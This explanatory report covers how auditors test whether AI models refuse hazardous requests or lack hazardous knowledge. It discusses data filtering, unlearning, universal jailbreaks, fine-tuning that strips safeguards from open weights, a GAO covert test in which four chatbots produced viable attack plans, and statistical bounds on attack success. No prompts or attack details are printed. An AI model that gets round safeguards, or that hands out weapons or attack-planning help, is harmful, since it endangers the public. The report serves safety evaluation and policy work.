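# Auditing refusal and certifying the absence of hazardous knowledge in AI models

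## What does it mean to say that a model refuses, or that it does not know?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and produce new text in response to a user's input. Some of what they learn could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. A developer who wants to keep such help from malicious users has two broad defences. The developer can leave the knowledge in the model and make the model refuse to share it, or ensure that the model lacks the knowledge. Both are safeguards, meaning measures that stop a model, or the service around it, from giving harmful help. An outside auditor or regulator then has to find out whether the defence works, and showing that a model refuses takes quite different evidence from showing that it does not know.

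### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a network of connected computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Post-training refines the model for use, and system integration adds other components, such as a chat interface or a content filter. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such components.

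Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand. The usual evidence that a model knows a fact is that some input leads the model to state it, since the weights contain no list of facts that an inspector could read.

Models acquire most of this knowledge during pretraining. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one open model, OLMo-7B, at successive points in its pretraining on 1,197 simple facts in twelve languages. For each fact, they also counted the training documents in which the subject and object appear together (France and Paris, for example). By the end of pretraining, the logarithm of that count and the chance of a correct answer had a correlation of 0.93. In English, a rule that predicted recall whenever the count was at least 108 was right 82% of the time. These figures come from one seven-billion-parameter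 model and facts such as capital cities, so the threshold of 108 does not carry over to virology. The dependence on repeated exposure is useful to a developer, who can remove documents that provide that exposure.

Learning a fact is also gradual. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study that pretrained several models on Wikipedia text, notes that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a model has learned a fact, since the model can sometimes make an educated guess from text about other facts. The study therefore measures recall as a function of how many times the model has encountered the fact.

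*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), written by the model's developers, states that filling gaps in factual knowledge after pretraining can be difficult on a limited computing budget. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that developers also struggle to delete knowledge or change it much once a model has internalised it.

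### Refusal training, classifiers, unlearning and filtering

In refusal training, a form of post-training, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it routinely declines such requests. The model's knowledge seems to survive this training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that post-training changed the internal signal associated with refusal but kept the model's representations of knowledge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that suppressing refusal in the model families researchers have tested does not establish that every model is built the same way.

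Classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe an imaginary developer who runs one classifier on every request to reject harmful ones, and another on the request and answer together to block harmful answers. The developer warns users who keep sending suspicious requests, and then closes their accounts.

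Unlearning changes a model after training so that it no longer shows selected knowledge. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful topics while keeping it normal on benign ones. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal but "has so far remained elusive technically", and that it may sacrifice too many beneficial uses.

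Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous documents before the model trains on them. The fullest public example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. It targeted a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. A list of key terms flagged suspect documents, and for part of the data a trained classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and restored some. The stricter version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

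Filters of this kind can remove a lot of material they aren't meant to. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it removed belonged to the target. In experiments on models of up to 521 million parameters, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also reports far worse results when filtering began only towards the end of training.

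Readers can therefore conclude little from the word "filtered" alone in a developer's documentation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering among the developers' safety measures, but the filters it describes removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content. The developers leave detection tailored to individual harms for later models. Nothing in the report's description of filtering supports a claim that Beam lacks hazardous knowledge, and the developers make no such claim there.

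Some researchers would rather leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Hazardous and benign expertise share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, and *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) found that a model refuses more selectively when it retains more knowledge of the hazardous field. On this view, a developer who deletes too much of that knowledge gets a model that also refuses legitimate scientists.

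### The refusal claim and the absence claim

A refusal claim says that a model or service will not give harmful help when asked, within a stated range of attackers and effort. It needs to specify the attacker, the attacker's access, the budget of time and money, and the target capability, meaning the harmful help the attacker wants. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from a British government body, recommends that a developer begin by stating what the safeguards must prevent, ideally with the threat actors and the assumptions.

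Clymer and colleagues give an example of such detail. Their attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and they count any project on which the novice spends more than two weeks as a misuse attempt. They score answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the one the model would give without its safeguards. A refusal claim in this style would be that no such novice, using ordinary accounts on the chat service and spending up to 100 hours (a figure invented for illustration) trying to get around the safeguards, obtains answers scoring near 1 to a listed set of requests.

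An absence claim is the claim that a model lacks given hazardous knowledge, in the sense that getting the knowledge from the model takes about as much effort as getting it without the model. The definition compares effort because models learn gradually, which makes it hard to say exactly when a model contains a piece of knowledge. It does not require that the model could never acquire the knowledge, since anyone with enough data and effort can teach it to any capable model.

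Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let *c*(*s*) be the cost of an attempt *s*, *B* the budget and *T* the target.

- Refusal claim: for every attempt *s* that the stated attacker can make through the stated access with *c*(*s*) ≤ *B*, *s* does not yield *T*.
- Absence claim: *C*₁ ≥ (1 − δ) × *C*₀, where *C*₀ is the lowest cost at which the attacker could get *T* without the model, *C*₁ is the lowest cost with it, and δ is a small tolerance that puts a number on "about as much".

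Suppose that a determined outsider would need 200 days to assemble some body of knowledge from the scientific literature, and let δ be 0.1. The absence claim is then that no use of the model lets the outsider assemble it in under 180 days. If somebody extracts the knowledge from the weights in a week, the claim is false, no matter how many test questions the model failed beforehand.

Put this way, the absence claim also has a budget, (1 − δ) × *C*₀. The developer picks the budget in a refusal claim, but the budget in an absence claim depends on factors outside the model: how good the textbooks are, how much the attacker already understands, and whether some other model supplies the knowledge. If a rival releases a model that has the knowledge, *C*₀ drops, and the absence claim becomes easier to satisfy and less valuable. *C*₀ is hard to estimate. Clymer and colleagues face a similar problem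 when they estimate the risk before anyone deploys the model, and they rely partly on surveys of specialists' judgement.

An estimate of what an attack requires has to include the materials the attacker supplies. Someone who retrains a model on hazardous text, for example, must first have that text. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the harmless research datasets and tests they worked from. Their filtered models could also use information that a user put in the prompt. This does not necessarily refute a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. As they observe, a user who can search for the document could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

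To say that a model refuses, or that it does not know, is to claim that no attempt to elicit the hazardous information within a given budget succeeds. One success refutes this claim, and no finite number of failures proves it. There are far too many possible attempts to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of just ten pieces, and real inputs can run to thousands. For an attacker who retrains the model, every choice of training data is a further attempt. Most of these attempts would be useless, but no one has a procedure for identifying all the useful ones in advance.

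Shah and colleagues warn that when a developer's own staff cannot misuse a model, it does not follow that outsiders cannot, because outsiders may try much harder. To compensate, they suggest giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede the same limit for their own attacks, which "can only offer a lower bound" on the worst that a model might do. A long run of failed attacks can still support a statistical limit on how often attacks of that kind succeed, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the model refuses or that it does not know.

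A successful attack refutes a refusal claim only if it falls within the claim's terms. If a team of specialists breaks a service after months of work, a refusal claim about novices with 100 hours still holds, though it may not hold for long once the specialists publish their method. A refusal claim should therefore state a date as well as the effort it covers, and the AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block) keep appearing.

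### Three kinds of access

How much an attacker can attempt depends on which part of the system the attacker can reach.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Refusal claim | Absence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Send inputs and read outputs | Meant to hold | Meant to hold |
| Fine-tuning service | Upload training data, then send inputs and read outputs | Meant to hold only where the developer also controls the uploads and the altered model | Meant to hold |
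| Weights | Copy, run and change the model | Not meant to hold beyond a small budget | Meant to hold; the hardest case |

Chat access includes the API (application programming interface), through which other software sends requests. With this access, the developer sees all the traffic and can run classifiers, ban accounts and repair faults. The same model may still come with different safeguards for different customers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major configuration rather than once per model. The refusal claim likewise applies to a particular configuration of a model.

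A fine-tuning service lets customers adapt a model with their own data while the developer keeps the weights. In the threat model of *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker with this access can only upload data and observe outputs. Even so, this gives the attacker much more influence over the model than chat does. *EvalSafetyGap* includes a study in which a little harmful fine-tuning greatly changed the behaviour of GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI never published. Customers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident, as ordinary, benign datasets have done (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A refusal claim tested on the original model therefore does not automatically apply to the customer's version.

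An attacker who has a model's weights can switch off every external classifier and retrain the model unobserved. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a closed model's weights can be stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), existing techniques for making open models resist misuse can be reversed with fewer than 100 training examples, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. The developer also cannot take back an open release. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A claim that such a model refuses can therefore hold against attackers with limited resources, but it probably offers little assurance against a state or a rich criminal group.

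An absence claim is useful when an attacker can remove the classifiers and refusals. If the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, removing them exposes nothing, and the attacker must supply what is missing. A developer who makes the claim only about a chat service, where those safeguards are still in place, makes it where it matters least.

### Model R and Model F

Two hypothetical models with the same developer, design and size illustrate the contrast. The developer trains Model R, for "refuses", on the full collection of text, including hazardous documents, then gives it refusal training and offers it through a chat service with classifiers around it. The developer trains Model F, for "filtered", on the same collection after removing the documents on the hazardous topic. Commercial chat models that rely on refusal training and classifiers resemble Model R. The nearest real counterparts to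 Model F are the models of O'Brien and colleagues.

An auditor asks each model the same dangerous question. Model R declines, with something like "I can't help with that". Model F may well give the same reply, because a developer can add refusal training to a filtered model, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* did in its experiments. Without refusal training, F might reply that it has no reliable information, or it might give a fluent but wrong answer.

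If both models decline, the transcript gives the auditor very little evidence of why. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched questions: one that a model should decline because it cannot know the answer, one that it should decline for safety, and a harmless twin of each. In six models, they compared the internal change that separates each refusal from its twin. The two changes pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the later layers of the network.

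An auditor with access to a model's internals might therefore sometimes tell one kind of refusal from the other. That would still not show what the model knows, because a filtered model with refusal training can decline on safety grounds a question it could not have answered anyway. The unanswerable questions in the study also concerned fictional or unsupported things, which differ from real knowledge that a developer has filtered out.

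A wrong answer from Model F is also hard to check in practice. Only somebody who already has the hazardous knowledge can recognise the answer as wrong, so the auditor needs a specialist or a set of questions that specialists have prepared. Asking about a wider range of subjects helps only near the removed topic, since O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The developer of Model R can more simply show that the knowledge is there by letting the auditor question a version without refusal training or classifiers. One detailed, correct answer from that version is enough. Model F's developer has no equivalent demonstration, because no single answer shows that knowledge is missing.

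## How do auditors test refusal, and what have they found?

An auditor can test a refusal claim directly by trying to break it. For Model R, the hypothetical chat service with refusal training and classifiers, skilled people would try to get harmful answers and record how far they got. This is red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a safeguard to measure or improve it, and most of the public evidence on refusal comes from it. The outcome depends heavily on who attacks, what access they have and what they count as success, so the auditor has to settle these points before the attacks begin.

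### A refusal audit, step by step

The AI Security Institute sets out five steps in its principles for safeguard evaluation. The guidance is for developers and comes with a template of concrete questions for them to answer, though outsiders have a part in several steps.

The developer starts by stating a requirement. Usage policies usually forbid certain uses of the model, such as malicious cyber attacks. The Institute recommends rewriting such a rule as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out those attacks. An auditor can't test whether every user will obey a policy, but can test whether the safeguards stop those who don't. For Model R, the requirement would be the earlier refusal claim about a novice with 100 hours.

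Next, the developer lists its safeguards, which the Institute sorts by what they do. System safeguards, such as Model R's refusal training and classifiers, keep users from getting harmful behaviour out of the service. Access safeguards keep attackers off the service, for instance by closing their accounts. Maintenance safeguards, such as a programme that pays outsiders to report new bypasses, keep the others effective. The Institute's principles don't cover protection against theft of the model, so a regulator learns nothing from such an audit about what a thief could do with the weights. The developer may also withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties, which can leave an outside auditor attacking a system they only partly understand.

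Gathering evidence takes most of the effort. The Institute's list of methods includes red-teaming, static evaluations and automated attacks that use AI. A static evaluation runs a fixed set of harmful requests through the service. It costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it exactly on later models. But the requests stay the same when the safeguards change, whereas a human red-teamer reads each refusal and tries something else. Testers can attack all the safeguards at once or single components. Testing single components is worth the effort because a service may depend on one classifier, and the developer would want to know that before somebody gets past it. The Institute also wants third parties to collect the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

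How much a third party can learn depends on the developer's cooperation. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the Institute on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, in what OpenAI describes as joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, the company provided prototypes of its safeguards, test models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. The test models without guardrails are especially useful because an auditor can put the same questions to the protected and unprotected versions and see how much of the unprotected model's help a jailbreak recovers.

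In the fourth step, the developer plans how to repeat the tests after release. In the last step, it combines the evidence and this plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The Institute sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise the justification, and in publishing a redacted version. Its outline sets no pass mark, such as a number of hours for which a service must withstand an expert. That is probably sensible, since a level of effort that is acceptable for one harm may be far too low for another. But without a pass mark, the developer judges its own evidence unless a reviewer has the power to object.

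### What the testers measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. NBC News used it in 2025 to test a jailbreak on several OpenAI models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, gave explicit answers to 243 of 250 harmful queries (97.2%). GPT-5 refused in all 20 of its tests, but this result is less certain because, by the statistical rule of three, no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

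The reporters also succeeded in 49% of their attempts on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that ChatGPT sometimes switched users to after they reached their usage limits. An auditor who tested only GPT-5 would have missed this, so a claim about a service's refusals has to cover every model that may answer.

An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when the attack success rate is low. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 95% when *p* is 1% and *k* is 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps running into the same effective classifier will do worse. A 1% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers allowed for each request.

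Results also depend on how the requests are worded. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots with prompts that hinted at a would-be attacker's outlook, for example through racist language. ASIS International reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Because the prompts did little to hide the user's intent, these figures are a poor guide to how the chatbots would respond to a practised attacker, who would hide it.

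Almost every attempt to jailbreak a well-defended service fails, so the success rate is near zero whether the defence would fall within a day or last a year. The Institute's testers therefore measure how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. A serious misuse project takes many exchanges with the model, so a single careless answer would not get an attacker far. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information from the model.

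The number of hours an expert needs to break a service corresponds closely to the budget in a refusal claim. If an expert breaks a service in seven hours, the quickest successful attack takes at most seven hours of expert work, and possibly less, since another expert might have found a faster way. The figure also depends on the expert's skill and on which attacks are already in circulation, and Davies himself calls it "a pretty rough metric".

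Neither measure accounts for legitimate users. A model that declines everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a refusal audit also needs to measure the share of harmless requests that the service declines. Even a low rate can mean many refusals. In an invented example, a service receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95 of those along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then turns away about 5,000 legitimate users to stop 95 harmful requests. Reducing that number is hard because legitimate users and attackers can ask the same question. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, gave NBC News the example of a student writing a term paper on how viruses spread in a subway car and a terrorist plotting an attack there.

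A developer can make jailbreaks harder to find simply by blocking more requests, and a measure based only on expert hours would count this as an improvement. The Institute published its effort figures without a rate of wrong refusals, so readers can tell that some services have become harder to break, but not how much of that gain came from refusing legitimate users.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

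The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they attacked. The jailbreaks reliably produced information that the companies' policies forbid, with nearly the accuracy of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. It would therefore have been false to claim that any of these systems refuses everyone, regardless of their skill and time.

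The effort needed to get past refusals has changed much more than whether auditors succeed. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public vulnerability. The later system required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Davies gives more comparisons from the same line of work.

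| Comparison | Less effort | More effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful content) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | Davies |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |

The 40-fold rise is progress, and Davies says he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier. But it compares only two systems, and part of the gap comes from the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. Once somebody publishes the jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, the next person may need only minutes to apply it, unless the developer fixes the fault first. The Institute's reasons for the improvement include better safety training, extra real-time monitoring,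 and the greater effort several companies now put into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly.

The testers scored this pair of systems by how often the model complied after the jailbreak. The Institute points out that compliance may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. It also expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. That seems likely, but it is not a measured result, and the refusal claims developers most want to make are about novices.

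Defences are much weaker outside biology. The same model that withstands attack for about five hours on biological requests may produce other harmful content after ten minutes. Some monitoring components target a single category of misuse, and the Institute suggests that categories with few benign uses may be easier to defend without interfering with legitimate work. Coverage can be patchy even within a category, and the testers found some malicious requests that a model answered without a jailbreak. An auditor who reads that a system withstood hours of expert attack should therefore check which requests the experts tried.

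Differences in robustness between providers come mostly from how much they invest in safeguards. The Institute compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, using data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many different models. The relationship was positive but weak, with an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer does not strengthen the safeguards to match. Auditors therefore need to test each new version of a model, even if it is more capable than the last.

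Open-weight models have improved least. Davies reports "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights. According to the written summary published with his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, though he does not give that figure in the talk. In the Institute's own comparison, experts broke open-weight models much faster than the best-defended closed models, but in about the same time as closed models from less careful providers, or well-defended models on less protected topics. A closed model with poor safeguards may therefore be little harder to break than an open one, although its developer can still repair it.

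Davies expects attacks to keep growing more sophisticated, since his team has found new ones each time the defenders improved. The Institute still thinks strong safeguards on the most capable systems are worth having, because they can delay dangerous capabilities becoming cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. On that view, a refusal claim that holds for a limited time against a limited attacker has some value if they use the time to prepare.

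### The GAO's covert test

The Institute's testers work with the companies whose systems they attack. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, instead tested four chatbots without the companies' knowledge. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which Senator Maggie Hassan had requested.

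GAO chose the four most used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Experts helped it choose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill or injure many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. It assigned two platforms at random to each scenario and identified them in its results only as A to D. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

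All four platforms resisted somewhat by denying requests, removing information or suspending accounts. Investigators bypassed the safeguards on all of them with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The plans included a method and specific targets, and three also suggested a time, ranging from a season to an exact date and hour. The report omits the prompts and plan details so that nobody can copy them.

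GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. However, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and other responses contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Investigators changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. GAO examined whether the information could help someone plan an attack and did not assess whether the attack would have succeeded.

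One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. The suspension was an access safeguard in the Institute's terms, but a real attacker would already have had the plan. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether these deletions were safety measures or errors.

Even a few trials can refute a refusal claim. If any of these companies had claimed that nobody with an ordinary account could get a usable attack plan in 12 hours, GAO's result would be strong evidence against it, at least for the version tested. For most other purposes, the test is too small. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the results reflected a single point in time, and that they did not support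 comparisons among platforms. GAO's 12 hours also can't be compared with the Institute's seven, because GAO timed the production of one plan, while the Institute timed the discovery of a jailbreak that works across a whole class of requests. Neither of GAO's scenarios involved biological misuse, where the Institute found the strongest defences.

A more serious difficulty is determining how much of each plan came from the chatbot, because investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the rest, and asked it to clarify where the details came from. GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. If the investigators supplied an essential part themselves, the test would be weaker evidence against the safeguards than the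 headline result suggests.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline without AI, and so could not measure uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what its user could already do. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope. However, GAO's summary page states that the information was not new and that the platforms assembled it "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO had no comparison group of investigators using only web searches, so this time saving is an estimate. Anthropic's objection affects how much harm the safeguards' failure would do, but not whether they failed, because the platforms gave help that the safeguards should have blocked.

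All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests, but their other replies differed in how they understood their obligations. Google pointed to its policy against dangerous uses and, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports, said that it expects users to follow it. The Institute wants developers to turn rules like this into requirements for their safeguards. Anthropic said that it layers its protections because it assumes that any single one can fail. In a letter that Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes, it also asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that its moderation varies by account and that the paid US accounts GAO used are lower-risk than free or foreign ones, though an attacker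 could presumably buy one too.

OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported that Astra generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and that the model refused the prompts behind three earlier responses that OpenAI accepted had fallen short of its policies. GAO's report contains no independent check of these results. The replay was in effect a static evaluation, because investigators had written the prompts to get past an older model. Investigators facing Astra would have changed their prompts in response to its refusals, so the replay shows that the old attack works less well, but not how long a new one would take.

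If the three deficient responses were among the 325 that OpenAI reviewed, the failure rate by its count was about 1%. Representatives of one company, which GAO did not name, similarly told the agency that about a third of more than 300 prompts had drawn benign answers and another third refusals, while others had been redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who presented the findings, was unimpressed because his investigators had still obtained the information they wanted. An audit that reported only the share of harmful responses would have made the safeguards look nearly perfect, even though GAO judged the resulting plan largely viable.

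## What does a passed refusal test prove?

An auditor may one day attack Model R without obtaining a single harmful answer. Public audits have rarely ended that way, but developers who invest in safeguards are working towards it, and a regulator will have to decide how far to rely on such a result. The result would support a precise statistical claim about attempts like the auditor's, but extending that claim to other attempts would require assumptions.

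### Three thousand refusals in a row

Suppose the auditor draws attack attempts at random from a large collection, and each succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record is certain if *p* is zero, but it is also fairly likely if *p* is merely small. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the largest plausible *p* by setting the chance of a clean record to 5%:

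- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

This is the rule of three, which gave the 15% limit for GPT-5's 20 refusals. The exact limit is 13.9%, and the difference is negligible by a few thousand attempts. Surgeons have the same problem with a new technique that has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written for them, takes the rule from the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because it has had no bad outcomes so far.

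If Model R refuses in all of 3,000 trials, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the success rate of attacks is at most 0.1%. This means that if the true rate were higher, the model would refuse in all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. But at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but the auditor cannot determine that from 3,000 trials. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of any success, the auditor would need to see the model refuse in all of about 58,000 trials.

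Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. To learn more from a small test, they estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. If the requests have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and a few requests with high probabilities can account for most of it. The highest probabilities grew predictably as the researchers added requests, which let them extrapolate from 900 requests to 90,000. In 86% of their misuse forecasts, the estimate fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for spotting problems early, but a tenfold error is large for a regulator with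 a fixed threshold.

A single success rate also hides differences between requests. An average of 0.1% could mean that every request succeeds once in a thousand tries, or that one request in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the probability vary across requests and fit its distribution to 100 tries at each. They then predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries, with an average error of under two percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so an auditor who allows one attempt per request could focus on the wrong attack.

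Feng and colleagues treat the fitted values as specific to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge (the program that decides whether an answer is harmful), so the prediction may change if the requests do. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they simulate attackers who do not adapt.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

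Repeated tries can succeed because a model's answer is partly random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Some tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the auditor sees only one of an enormous number of possible answers. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes et al., 2026) proposes measuring how likely the harmful alternatives are.

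Starting from the request, the researchers follow at most the two most likely next tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 possible openings. A second model labels each opening as harmful or safe. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones gives the chance that the model begins a harmful response, at least among the openings they followed. They tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, first stated plainly and then wrapped in 18 known jailbreak templates.

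| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests, greedy decoding | Harmful probability, plain requests | Requests on which some template worked | Highest harmful probability across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

All four models look perfect in the first column, but the hidden probability differs about a hundredfold between Llama and Mistral. By this measure, someone who sent Mistral plain requests and let it answer with its usual randomness would get a harmful opening about one time in five. With the templates, Mistral scores below both Qwen models, so a model's behaviour on plain requests is a poor guide to how it ranks under attack.

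To test whether the measure predicts harmful answers, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template per model, and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between predicted and observed harm ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. That is strong enough for a red team to decide where to look first, but not to certify anything. The measure covers only eight tokens, and an answer that opens helpfully may still turn into a refusal, or the reverse. It leaves out harmful answers on less likely branches, so a score of zero would not rule them out. The measure also doesn't cover the classifiers around a service like Model R. An outside auditor would need the model's token probabilities too, and getting those usually requires the developer's cooperation.

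### Attackers who choose their inputs

The statistical bound limits the average success rate over the collection from which the auditor drew the attempts, but an attacker has no reason to draw from that collection. If one phrasing in a billion gets past Model R, the chance that 3,000 random phrasings include it is about three in a million. The audit would almost certainly find no successes, and its conclusion that the average rate is below 0.1% would be correct. Someone who found the phrasing would still succeed every time. Skilled attackers search for such exceptions. An auditor's red team does too, which improves the test but violates the bound's assumption that trials are independent. Three thousand variations on one idea may provide little more evidence than a handful of separate attempts.

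The rule of three can still apply when attackers adapt if the auditor counts people instead of prompts. For the refusal claim about novices with 100 hours, one trial would be a novice's whole 100 hours, including everything learned along the way. If 30 novices work separately and all fail, then with 95% confidence, at most about 10% of novices like them would succeed. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 novices and 30,000 hours. The bound would still cover only people like the recruits, using the methods available at the time.

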